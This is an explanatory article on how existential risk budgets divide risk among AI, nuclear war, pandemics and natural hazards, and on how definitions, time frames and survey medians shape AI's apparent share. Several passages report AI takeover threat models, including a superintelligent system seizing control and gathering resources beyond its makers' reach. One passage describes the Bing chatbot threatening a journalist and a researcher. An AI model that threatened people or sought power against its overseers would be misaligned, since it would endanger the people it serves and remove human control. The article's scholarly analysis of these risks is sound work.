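# AI's share of existential risk compared with nuclear war, pandemics and other hazards

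## How a risk budget divides existential risk among hazards

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its chance of a worthwhile future. Philosophers, scientists and forecasters have estimated it since at least the 1990s, and many also ask whether the largest contributor is nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids, volcanoes or artificial intelligence (AI). Some have published a risk budget, which gives a probability for each hazard over the same period and for the same kind of outcome, usually with a total. Most published budgets put AI at the top. The size of AI's lead, and sometimes whether it leads at all, depends partly on choices unrelated to AI: what counts as a catastrophe, how long the period is, and which other hazards are included.

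### Which outcome counts

An existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) gives this definition in *The precipice* and divides such catastrophes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation that is never reversed, and a dystopia in which civilisation survives but stays locked into a terrible form. An earlier definition, from Bostrom (2013) in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, covers much the same outcomes but also includes permanent stagnation, in which people survive but never develop the technology they could have had.

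Extinction, the death of all humans, is the narrower notion. (The organisers of a large 2022 forecasting tournament counted any world population below 5,000 as extinction.) It is easier to define, but Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that it leaves out cases that analysts worry about just as much. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds, or an oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. The broader notion requires permanence, which is hard to check. Greaves points out that someone living just after such a takeover could not know for certain that it would last.

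A global catastrophe is less severe than an existential one, and authors set different thresholds for it. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the field, cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage and another of the deaths of 10% of the world's population. The 2022 tournament set the threshold at the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years.

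A hazard's share of a risk budget can depend heavily on which outcome the budget counts. Suppose a crop blight has a 10% chance this century of starving more than a tenth of humanity. In one such famine in fifty, humanity never recovers, and in one in a thousand, everyone dies. The blight then scores 10% as a global catastrophe, 0.2% as an existential catastrophe and 0.01% as extinction. A second hazard has a 1% chance of happening and always kills everyone, so it scores 1% on all three counts. The blight is ten times as likely as the second hazard to cause a global catastrophe, a fifth as likely to cause an existential one, and a hundredth as likely to cause extinction. A permanent dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe but barely register in a budget that counts deaths, since it might kill few people.

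The existential version has an advantage for comparing hazards, because a budget ranks them by probability alone. That is fair only if the outcomes are about equally bad, an assumption that the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Total existential risk* makes explicit. The assumption is reasonable when every outcome destroys nearly the whole future. It fails with a threshold of 10% dead, because a disaster that kills 11% of people counts the same as one that kills everyone.

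Published estimates mix these outcomes. Michael Aird's database of existential risk estimates (2020) groups them by hazard, but he warns that most entries under one heading do not measure exactly the same thing. One set, by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, gives the chance of "infinite impact", meaning that civilisation collapses and never recovers or that all human life ends. This definition seems to exclude dystopia. Other entries measure something other than the probability of a catastrophe. For instance, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated how much the risk of failing to align AI with human aims reduces the expected value of the future.

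### What else the estimator has to choose

Risk estimates need to cover the same period before they can be compared. Ord's century ends in 2120, while a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk asked about extinction before 2100, and the philosopher John Leslie gave a figure of at least 30% for the next five centuries. Aird converts each to a probability over a century. If *p* is the probability over *T* years and the risk is the same every year, the probability over a century is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(100/*T*), which turns Leslie's 30% into about 6.9%. Assuming a constant yearly risk is reasonable for asteroids, but much less so for a new technology whose danger may fall mostly within a decade or two.

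A hazard's rank also depends on how the estimator groups risks. Splitting one hazard into two entries moves both down the ranking without reducing the risk. The 2008 survey had separate questions for nanotechnology weapons and nanotechnology accidents, and its pandemic questions concerned only "the single biggest" engineered or natural pandemic, a narrower category than all pandemics together. Combining hazards moves them up the ranking. Ord's table has a single entry for "other" human-caused risks, which covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

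The scope of the AI line is also unclear. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, could not tell which scenarios Ord's line for "unaligned artificial intelligence" covers. It clearly includes a system that seizes control to pursue its own goal. It may or may not include a system that obeys a malicious owner, makes a catastrophic mistake while trying to help, or upsets the balance between nuclear powers. The last of these could also be counted under nuclear war. If Ord's AI line excludes any of these scenarios, AI's full share of his budget would be larger than the line shows.

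Estimators also differ over whether to count future efforts to avert the danger. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, read most estimates as "business as usual" figures, which assume that people will keep working against each risk about as hard as they do now. They suspect that such figures generally overstate the danger. Ord instead allowed for the response he expects, and wrote that his figures would otherwise have been substantially higher. This choice can change the ranking of hazards as well as the total risk. For example, two hazards that each stand at 4% under business as usual would no longer be equal if the estimator allowed for a vigorous response to one and none to the other.

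Some budgets also have a line for hazards that nobody has thought of yet. Ord's does, at about 1 in 30. ÓhÉigeartaigh suggests that technologies not yet developed may plausibly be the greatest direct risk of extinction. Tobias, a commenter on Aird's post, thought Ord's figure was too high. He argued that if unknown hazards had a 3% chance of killing everyone, smaller versions that kill a tenth of the population should occur much more often, and nobody has observed them. Aird and others replied that the line mostly covers things not yet invented, which could not have caused small disasters yet. That seems right, but it also means that an estimator can learn little from past experience about whether the figure should be 3% or 0.3%.

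### Totals and shares

If the hazards are independent, so that one of them striking makes another neither more nor less likely, humanity gets through the period only by surviving each in turn. The chance of that is the product of the separate survival chances, and the total risk is what remains:

total = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

The total risk is a little less than the sum of the lines when at least two of them are above zero, because the sum double-counts every future in which two hazards would both have struck.

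A hazard's share of existential risk is its probability divided by either the stated total risk or the sum of the named hazards' probabilities. The sum is often all a reader has when the author gives no total. In an invented budget with three hazards at 20%, 10% and 5%, the sum is 35%, but the total risk is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95), or 31.6%, if the hazards are independent.

| Hazard | Probability | Share of stated total | Share of the sum |
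|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 63% | 57% |
| B | 10% | 32% | 29% |
| C | 5% | 16% | 14% |
| All three | 31.6% | 111% | 100% |

The first set of shares adds up to more than 100%, again because of the double counting. Adding a 10% line for unforeseen hazards raises the stated total to 38.4% and lowers A's share of it from 63% to 52%, but A's share of the three named hazards stays at 57%. The same 20% can therefore be reported as anything from about half of the risk to nearly two thirds. The order of A, B and C doesn't change, and the double counting hardly matters when every probability is small.

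People often treat the lines of a risk budget as shares of the total. For example, *Critical Review of The Precipice* (Fodor 2020) takes Ord's one in six as roughly seventeen percentage points and assigns ten of them to AI. This is exact only if each line gives the probability that its hazard is the one that causes the catastrophe, since humanity can lose its future only once.

Independence is a simplification, and *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* objects to treating hazards as nearly separate causes. If hazards tend to strike in the same futures, perhaps because a badly governed world is exposed to all of them, the total is lower than the formula gives. The total is just A's 20% if B and C strike only in futures where A does, and the full 35% if no two hazards ever coincide. A's share of the stated total could be anywhere from 57% to 100%, even though the budget's estimate for each hazard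 stays the same.

### Why survey medians do not add up

When a budget comes from a survey, the organisers usually report the median answer to each question, with half of the answers above it and half below. Unlike one person's estimates, the medians for individual hazards may not add up to the median total, even when all of them are reported correctly. For example, three respondents might each give 10% to a different one of three hazards and 1% to each of the other two. The median for every hazard is then 1%, so the medians sum to 3%. But every respondent puts the total at about 12%, so the median total is also about 12%, four times the sum of the medians.

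Beard and colleagues describe the same problem when medians are multiplied. A group's median probability that superintelligence arrives, multiplied by its median probability that superintelligence then causes extinction, can differ substantially from its median probability of extinction from superintelligence.

In the 2008 survey, the seven hazard medians that Aird lists sum to about 13.6%, but the median for the overall risk of extinction is 19%. Part of the gap may arise because medians of separate risks need not add up to the median of the total, and part could come from hazards outside the seven. Dividing one of the seven medians by 19% gives a number that looks like a share of the risk, but it need not be the share that any respondent had in mind.

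Averages do sum correctly, but a few very high answers can dominate them. On the forecasting site Metaculus in July 2019, the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 1% and the mean was 8%.

### What stands behind each line

Some estimates in a risk budget come from counts of past events, and others come from physical models, expert surveys or one person's considered guess. Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources and found that 45% of them, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

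| Hazard | Main kinds of evidence |
|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Telescope surveys, orbital models, past impacts |
| Supervolcanic eruption | Frequency in the geological record |
| Natural pandemic | Past outbreaks, influenza models, expert elicitation |
| Engineered pandemic | Extrapolation from smaller events, chains of probabilities for laboratory accidents, surveys |
| Nuclear war | History and near misses, fault trees, surveys; climate models for the aftermath |
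| Climate change | Adapted climate models, personal judgement |
| AI | Surveys, personal judgement |

The natural hazards have the best records. Astronomers have tracked 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 1 in 120,000 chance of an impact of that size in the coming century. Eruptions on the scale of Toba, 74,000 years ago, are harder to date, and estimates of the interval between them range from 60,000 to 6 million years. One team used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate that the chance of extinction by natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. Historical records omit any catastrophes that would have prevented human observers from existing.

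Nuclear war and engineered pandemics have little historical record, so analysts estimate their probability by breaking them into steps. The engineer Martin Hellman multiplied the probabilities of four steps that would lead from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis to nuclear war. Others have built fault trees, which trace a failure back through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. These methods look more objective than they are. Beard and colleagues report two estimates of the chance that influenza research sets off a pandemic that differ by a factor of more than ten million, even though both used the same simple model.

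Climate change has the most elaborate models, but they were not designed to study catastrophe. The worst outcomes therefore appear as outliers, and readers disagree about whether to take them seriously or dismiss them as model failures.

For AI there is no comparable record of disasters and no physical model, so estimators ask people for their judgment. A survey of 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, found that between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something equally bad. Beard and colleagues rate surveys of this kind as medium for rigour and low for their handling of uncertainty, and they rate individual opinion lower on both. Bostrom accepts that no rigorous method yields precise probabilities for future technologies, but argues that a risk does not become negligible because it is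 hard to quantify. He also notes that a very small estimate is only as good as the analysis behind it. If a model puts a hazard at one in a million, and there is a one in a thousand chance that the model is badly wrong, most of the real risk may come from the chance of that error.

Even for well-measured hazards, estimating the chance that an event would permanently destroy humanity's future requires judgement. Astronomers can say how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but scholars disagree about whether anyone would survive a ten-kilometre one. For nuclear war, they also disagree about an earlier step, how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. One team of modellers estimates that a war between Russia and the United States would kill more than 5 billion people, and another expects less soot and a milder outcome. Neither result establishes whether the survivors would rebuild. For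 AI, both the chance of the event and the chance that humanity never recovers from it have to be estimated by judgement.

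## Budgets that put AI first, from 2008 to the present

In July 2008, when AI systems could do little, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford answered an informal questionnaire about AI and other hazards. For each hazard, they guessed the chance that, before 2100, it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the medians.

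| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
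| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Overall risk | n/a | n/a | 19% |

AI tied with weapons made by molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of single molecules) as the most likely cause of extinction, each with a median estimate of 5%. AI's 5% is about 26% of the median total and about 28% of the sum of the eight lines, although that sum counts nuclear wars twice because the line for all wars includes them. Both shares are rough, since medians for separate hazards need not add up to the median total. The median estimate was 1% for nuclear war and 4% for all wars.

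Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and expected several biases to have affected the guesses. One was the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. The list of hazards omitted climate disasters, asteroids and a totalitarian world government, which came up only when respondents suggested risks of their own. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes also probably worry about them more than most.

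### AI's rank rises with the severity of the outcome

AI comes first only in the last column of the 2008 table. For disasters that kill at least a million people, its 10% is the second-lowest figure. For a billion deaths it is level with natural pandemics and at half the level of nuclear war. It then reaches the top because its median doesn't fall at all between a billion deaths and extinction, while every other hazard's median drops by at least half. Taken at face value, the medians say that an AI disaster big enough to kill a billion people would kill everyone, whereas only one nuclear catastrophe of that size in ten would. (Ratios of medians are only a loose guide to what any one respondent believed.)

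The same pattern is much more pronounced in a later budget, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), a report for the Global Challenges Foundation that collected existing estimates for twelve hazards. It gives probabilities both for infinite impact (extinction or unrecoverable collapse) and for an "infinite threshold", a lesser disaster that could set off a chain of events ending in infinite impact. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the implied chance that a disaster at the threshold leads to infinite impact.

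| Hazard | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact | Implied chance of going all the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0–10% | 0–10% | Near certain |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% | 1 in 50 |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 100 |
| Extreme climate change | 5% | 0.01% | 1 in 500 |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% | 1 in 77 |
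| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Super-volcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% | 1 in 67 |

The estimates cover 100 years, except the one for climate change, which covers 200. Pamlin and Armstrong found no estimate of infinite impact for the other three hazards: ecological catastrophe, the collapse of the global economic and political system, and bad global governance.

AI's estimated probability is a range wide enough to allow almost any ranking. Among the infinite-impact figures, AI ranks first if its true probability is above 0.1%, first among hazards with a known cause if it is above 0.01%, and last if it is near zero. The other infinite-impact figures add up to about 0.135%, so AI's share of the total would be 99% at the top of its range, 88% if its probability were 1%, and zero at the bottom. For disasters at the threshold, AI's probability would have to exceed 5% for it to rank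 first, and even at 10% its share would be under a third.

Pamlin and Armstrong gave AI a range because they thought it was the hazard people knew least about. Nobody could describe a working dangerous AI, let alone the steps that would lead to one. The only available estimates came from a small group of people, many of whom had, in the report's words, "a passion for AI". Pamlin and Armstrong described all the figures in the budget as placeholders and thought some might change by orders of magnitude. They also noted that many experts saw synthetic biology as the most serious future risk, though they gave it a figure of only 0.01% for infinite impact.

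AI's figure is the same at both levels because the estimate treats the risk as "all or nothing". According to the executive summary, an extremely intelligent system would probably try to increase its own intelligence and gather as many resources as it could, whatever its original goals, and neither its makers nor a regulator could easily control it. If its goals gave no weight to human survival, it would have reason to build a world without people, so extinction would be more likely than a smaller disaster. The summary adds that such a capable AI could also protect humanity from most of the other hazards on the list.

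This argument applies only to AI disasters in which a system is too powerful for anyone to stop, not to those in which a weaker system kills millions through an error or because a terrorist uses it. The 2008 respondents seem to have allowed for such cases, since they thought an AI disaster with a million deaths was twice as likely as one with a billion. But AI ranks high in both budgets mainly because of the assumption that few AI disasters would stop short of existential catastrophe, and nobody had any record of AI disasters to check that against.

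### Ord's table and AI's share of it

The best-known budget is the table in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which covers the century to 2120. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* reproduces it. The two columns of shares below are calculated from Ord's figures.

| Hazard | Probability of existential catastrophe | Share of stated total | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 60% | 53% |
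| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 20% | 18% |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 | 20% | 18% |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 | 12% | 11% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.05% |
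| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 114% | 100% |

The lines add up to 19.0%, or about 1 in 5.3. If the hazards are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is

0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² ≈ 0.822

The last two lines of the table are too small to matter. If the hazards are independent, the total risk is about 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6. This rounds to Ord's 1 in 6, so his total is consistent with independence. AI's share of the unrounded total is 56%. The gap between 53% and 60% comes from double counting and rounding.

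On any of these measures, AI accounts for more than half of the risk. Its 10% slightly exceeds the combined 9.0% for everything else. It is a hundred times the figure for nuclear war but only three times the figure for engineered pandemics. Two catch-all categories, unforeseen risks and other human-caused risks, make up 5.3 of the 9.0 percentage points outside AI. Without the unforeseen category, AI's share of the sum would rise to 64%.

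Aird had expected environmental damage other than climate change, such as the loss of species or the exhaustion of vital resources, to be less dangerous than nuclear war, and was surprised that Ord gives both the same probability. He also noticed that Ord's 1 in 50 for other human-caused risks covers just five kinds of hazard, so Ord must rate at least one of them well above nuclear war. Divided evenly, that total would give each hazard a probability of 0.4%, four times the figure for nuclear war. Ord may therefore consider dystopia or nanotechnology a greater risk than nuclear war, though he lists neither separately.

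### The grounds for each line

The estimates for natural hazards have the firmest basis because they rest on humanity's record of survival. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1% risk of extinction each century, the chance of lasting this long would have been about 1 in 500 million. At 1 in 1,000 per century, the chance would have been 14%, and at 1 in 10,000, which is Ord's total for natural hazards, 82%. The record therefore makes a high natural risk very hard to believe, whatever one thinks about particular volcanoes or asteroids.

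The argument has limits, as Aird notes and Ord accepts. It applies better to extinction than to collapse or dystopia. It also fits natural pandemics poorly, because air travel and modern medicine have changed how diseases spread and how people fight them, so Ord counts these pandemics among future risks. The survival record also cannot set an upper limit on the risk from a new technology. It therefore supports the estimates at the bottom of the table but not those at the top, which rest on other arguments.

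In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord recalled one reason he had not put the risk from nuclear war above 1 in 1,000. He knew of no scientifically established way that an all-out war with present arsenals could lead to human extinction, and of no solid account of how it would end civilisation for good. In *The Precipice*, he had also called war between great powers unlikely for the foreseeable future, though he saw a definite risk of one over a whole century.

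Ord's climate estimate also depends on extremes, with much of the existential risk coming from the worst emissions combined with a climate that reacts more strongly to carbon than scientists expect. When he wrote the book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 4.5°C with two-thirds confidence, which left about a 1 in 6 chance of something higher. He also thought that climate change could do more damage by making other catastrophes more likely than by causing one directly. Aird quotes an interview in which Ord guessed that a century without climate change would have 0.1 to 1 percentage points less existential risk, which is at most a tenth of his AI figure.

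For engineered pandemics, Ord was especially concerned about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen deadlier or easier to spread to study it. He said pathogens escape from laboratories more often than most people realise. Very few people would want to release a catastrophic weapon on purpose, but as techniques become cheaper and simpler, more people could do it, and the chance that one of them would want to increases.

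In *The Precipice*, Ord bases his AI estimate on the overall view of AI researchers, which he takes to be roughly a one in two chance that AI agents able to outdo people at almost every task will arrive within the century. If nearly all the risk comes from such agents, his 1 in 10 estimate of existential risk from AI implies about a one in five chance that their arrival ends in existential catastrophe. Surveys support the one in two figure, but the one in five reflects Ord's own judgement about how hard it will be to give such agents acceptable goals, and whether their builders will try, since some may care more about winning wars or making profits.

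Ord focuses on an AI system that seizes control of the future, which he considers the most plausible way for AI to cause an existential catastrophe. He also mentions a gradual handover of power to machines and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. He says experts disagree about which is worst.

These grounds treat nuclear war and AI differently. The nuclear estimate is low because no one has established how nuclear war would lead to extinction, but no one has established this for AI either, and the AI estimate is a hundred times as high. One defence is that scientists have studied the effects of nuclear war for decades and could have found a route to extinction if it existed, so their failure to find one is some evidence against it. No one could do the same for an AI more capable than humans at almost everything before such an AI existed. But this only explains why AI's probability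 should be uncertain. To reach 10%, a reader also has to find the story of an AI taking control fairly convincing.

Ord grants in the book that the arguments about AI are "far from watertight". He suggests that a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 in 100 does not disagree with him by much, since modest evidence could move someone from one figure to the other, and either would make AI a global priority. That may be true for policy, but at 1 in 100 AI would fall to fourth place, behind engineered pandemics and both catch-all categories, and its share of the total risk would drop from 53% to 10%. The risk from AI would still be ten times his figure for nuclear war.

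### How far the figures could move

Ord warns in the caption to his table that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that gives a range of 3.3% to 30%. If the other estimates stay the same, AI's share of the sum ranges from 27% to 77%. Even if the AI estimate is three times too high and the nuclear war estimate three times too low, the risk from AI would still be eleven times that from nuclear war, at 3.3% against 0.3%. AI's lead over engineered pandemics is much less secure. An error of a factor of 3 in either estimate could make them equal, and smaller errors in both could put pandemics ahead.

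Aird found even this margin surprisingly narrow and suspected that uncertainty spanning orders of magnitude would be appropriate. A commenter on his post suggested that the margin came from rounding. Rounding to the nearest power of ten can put an estimate off by a factor of up to √10, about 3.2, so "a factor of 3" and "the right order of magnitude" would mean the same thing. Ord later said that he had usually rounded to the nearest factor of ten, but the explanation fits his estimates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 better than those of 1 in 30 and 1 in 50. The commenter also pointed out that nobody can check Ord's accuracy from these forecasts, because they cover too few events, most of them unlikely and far off.

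Ord's 60% share for AI also depends partly on which dangers he expects people to deal with. His estimates allow for humanity's response; without that allowance, he would put the total risk about twice as high, at 1 in 3. AI's share would still be 60% if every risk doubled, but it would be 80% if all the extra risk came from AI and 30% if none did. Someone who shared his view of the hazards but expected a stronger response to engineered pandemics and a weaker one to AI would give AI a larger share.

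### Ord's reassessment in 2024

In his 2024 talk, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI. He gave no new numbers because the old ones were rounded and none of the risks had moved far enough to change them.

Extreme warming now looked less likely for two reasons. Emissions were clearly below the worst of the IPCC's standard scenarios and heading for somewhere between the two mildest. The IPCC had also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide to 2.5 to 4°C, and put the chance that the true figure is below 5°C at 95%. Ord noted that people had lowered the risk by emitting less than they might have, whereas the research on warming showed that the danger had been smaller all along.

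Nuclear war had become more likely after Russia invaded Ukraine. The last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026, and Ord thought the most probable result was that arsenals would grow. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on reducing nuclear risk, had withdrawn from the field. Ord's low estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war assumed that there was no known way for present stockpiles to cause extinction, and he could not be sure this would hold if they grew a great deal. Even so, his estimate for nuclear war would have to rise a hundredfold to match his estimate for AI.

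Some changes raised the risk from pandemics and others lowered it. Covid-19 exposed weak institutions, and governments afterwards spent little on preparing for something worse. Gain-of-function research continued much as before. But researchers produced several different vaccines within a year, when the fastest previous development had taken ten. Ord was also hopeful about cleaner indoor air and genetic sequencing that can detect an unfamiliar pathogen. He expected AI to speed up biology and help people with little training make weapons, which would add to the risk counted under pandemics as well as under AI.

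Changes in AI after *The Precipice* affected the argument behind Ord's largest risk estimate. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that learned by trial and error to beat opponents. By 2024 they were language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing. Ord said that these were not inherently agents, so the scenario at the centre of his book did not directly apply to them. Their training text also contained a great deal about human values, so the problem had shifted from teaching a system what people value to making it care about those values. He also thought that models trained on human text might level off near human ability until developers found another method.

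Some of Ord's reassurance was conditional from the start. He expected people to build powerful agents out of language models, and developers have since done so routinely. They have also added much more trial-and-error training to the training on human text, which weakens the reason for expecting a plateau.

Ord's main example of bad behaviour was the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in 2023. It threatened revenge on a journalist over a critical article and threatened to kill an AI ethics researcher. Ord thought it was imitating a vengeful character rather than really pursuing vengeance, though the threats were systematic and would have counted as threats if a person had made them. This is evidence that a large company would release a system it could not control well, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a future system would try to seize power.

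Competition between companies worried him more. It had spread from a few specialised laboratories to some of the largest firms in the world, and he feared that they would push for risky releases and resist regulation. Governments had meanwhile started to act. Britain and the United States had set up safety institutes, and 28 countries and the European Union had agreed a declaration on AI risks.

Ord may be right that these changes roughly cancel out. But his figure stayed at 1 in 10 even though his main scenario had become less directly applicable, which suggests that the figure reflects a broad impression of how dangerous advanced AI will be more than one particular argument. Such a figure is harder to refute, and it is less clear how far new evidence about AI systems should change it.

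### Other estimates, and how independent they are

Two collections list other estimates for comparison. Beard and colleagues, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, include many in an appendix to their review. Aird's database overlaps with that list and adds later figures. Both collections contain some mistakes, so the original sources are worth checking. For example, Beard and colleagues state that the 2008 survey had no time frame. Aird rightly doubts this, since the survey asked about disasters before 2100. His own database lists the 2015 budget's figure for synthetic biology as 0.0001%, a hundredth of what Pamlin and Armstrong printed.

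Ord's total is close to the median of eight totals that Aird lists, which is 17.6% when they are converted to risk per century. The eight range from 1.25% to 51%. The estimates for AI on Aird's list vary even more, from 0.05%, by a critic of Ord, to 50%, by the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris. Several are between 5% and 10%. AI experts surveyed in 2017 put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 5%, and the researcher Rohin Shah first suggested about 5% and then about 9%. Paul Christiano put the expected loss from failing to align AI at about 10%, but said, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

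Armstrong's figures show how much an estimate depends on the question asked. In a 2014 interview, he put the chance that humanity would not survive AI at between a third and a half, and said that the number fluctuated a lot. The budget he published with Pamlin a year later went no higher than 10%. Part of the difference could be that the interview figure seems to assume that someone builds the AI, while the budget also has to allow for the chance that nobody does within the century. The budget drew on other people's estimates as well as his.

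One estimate would put nuclear war ahead of AI. In 2018 David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global disasters, estimated that the risk of full-scale nuclear war reduces humanity's long-term potential by about 0.29% a year. At a constant rate, that adds up to about 25% over a century, two and a half times Ord's figure for AI. Anders Sandberg adapted the same model and got 0.051% a year, or about 5% a century. Both figures measure expected loss rather than the probability of an existential catastrophe, so they can include wars that leave the future worse without destroying it. Denkenberger also based his estimate of that loss on a small survey, in which he wrote to 31 researchers and got seven answers, including his own. But the comparison shows that Ord's hundredfold gap between AI and nuclear war depends on a judgement about the aftermath of a war, and specialists who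 take the danger seriously can differ widely on that judgement.

Aird warns that the estimates in his database are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the estimators had seen one another's figures or worked together. The three budgets in this section are a clear example. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which published the 2008 survey. Armstrong and Ord were both research fellows there when Armstrong worked on the 2015 budget, and Pamlin and Armstrong thank Ord and Sandberg for their input. The survey did collect the views of a wider group of conference participants, and colleagues can reach the same conclusion because the arguments are good. But three budgets from such a small circle support AI's place at the top much less than three independent ones would.

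## How the 2022 forecasting tournament ranked AI, nuclear war and pathogens

A forecasting tournament in 2022 collected estimates from a much wider group than the Oxford circle behind the earlier budgets. Its generalist forecasters thought that nuclear weapons were the most likely cause of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, and that AI was the most likely cause of extinction. In the specialists' estimates, AI was the most likely cause of both.

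The economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who study forecasting, began planning the tournament in 2021. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that many people cited Ord's table even though it gave one person's views on hazards he did not specialise in. Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic attempt to ask a large group about all the hazards at once. Karger recalled, however, that some experts in the tournament told their teammates they were basing their forecasts on Ord's book, so the results were not entirely independent of Ord.

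### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger and Tetlock help to run, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts on questions such as who will win a foreign election or what gold will cost. The experts came from universities, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. The institute calls participants domain experts only on the hazard they specialise in, so a nuclear specialist is a domain expert on nuclear war but not on AI.

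The tournament had 59 questions, many about nearer events such as the cost of training the largest AI system. All participants had to forecast the chance of a global catastrophe (more than 10% of humans dead within five years) and of extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) from AI and from nuclear weapons. The organisers spent about six months on definitions and wrote three pages on AI alone. They had found that earlier statements about AI risk could mean anything from people being annoyed by AI to the end of humanity.

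Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) describes how the organisers next merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for another round of debate. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Participants wrote down their reasons throughout, and the written record runs to more than five million words. Even so, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the superforecasters and experts did not change each other's views much.

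Some of the prize money rewarded persuasive reasoning, with teammates voting on who had written the most useful comments and explanations. Accuracy was harder to reward, because a forecast for 2100 cannot earn a prize for decades and nobody would be alive to collect one for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the long-run outcomes are hard to find.

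The organisers used reciprocal scoring for every question about a date after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The score depended on the predictions about other people. Suppose a participant believes that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, but expects superforecasters to say 0.5% and experts to say 3%. She can enter 5% as her own forecast and still score well if her other two numbers are close to what those groups say.

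Reciprocal scoring assumes that people who can predict a well-informed group's answers also tend to be good at predicting the world. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this on questions whose answers could be checked. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and scored others on the actual outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. That is encouraging, but nobody knows whether the result carries over to unprecedented events 80 years away.

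### The separate questions on pathogens

The tournament's funders worried that written explanations of how a pathogen could kill billions might give someone ideas for using one. The organisers therefore kept questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament. They asked these questions only in surveys before and after it, and did not ask for reasons. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that all 89 superforecasters and 14 biorisk specialists completed the first survey, but only 73 superforecasters and 7 biorisk specialists completed the last.

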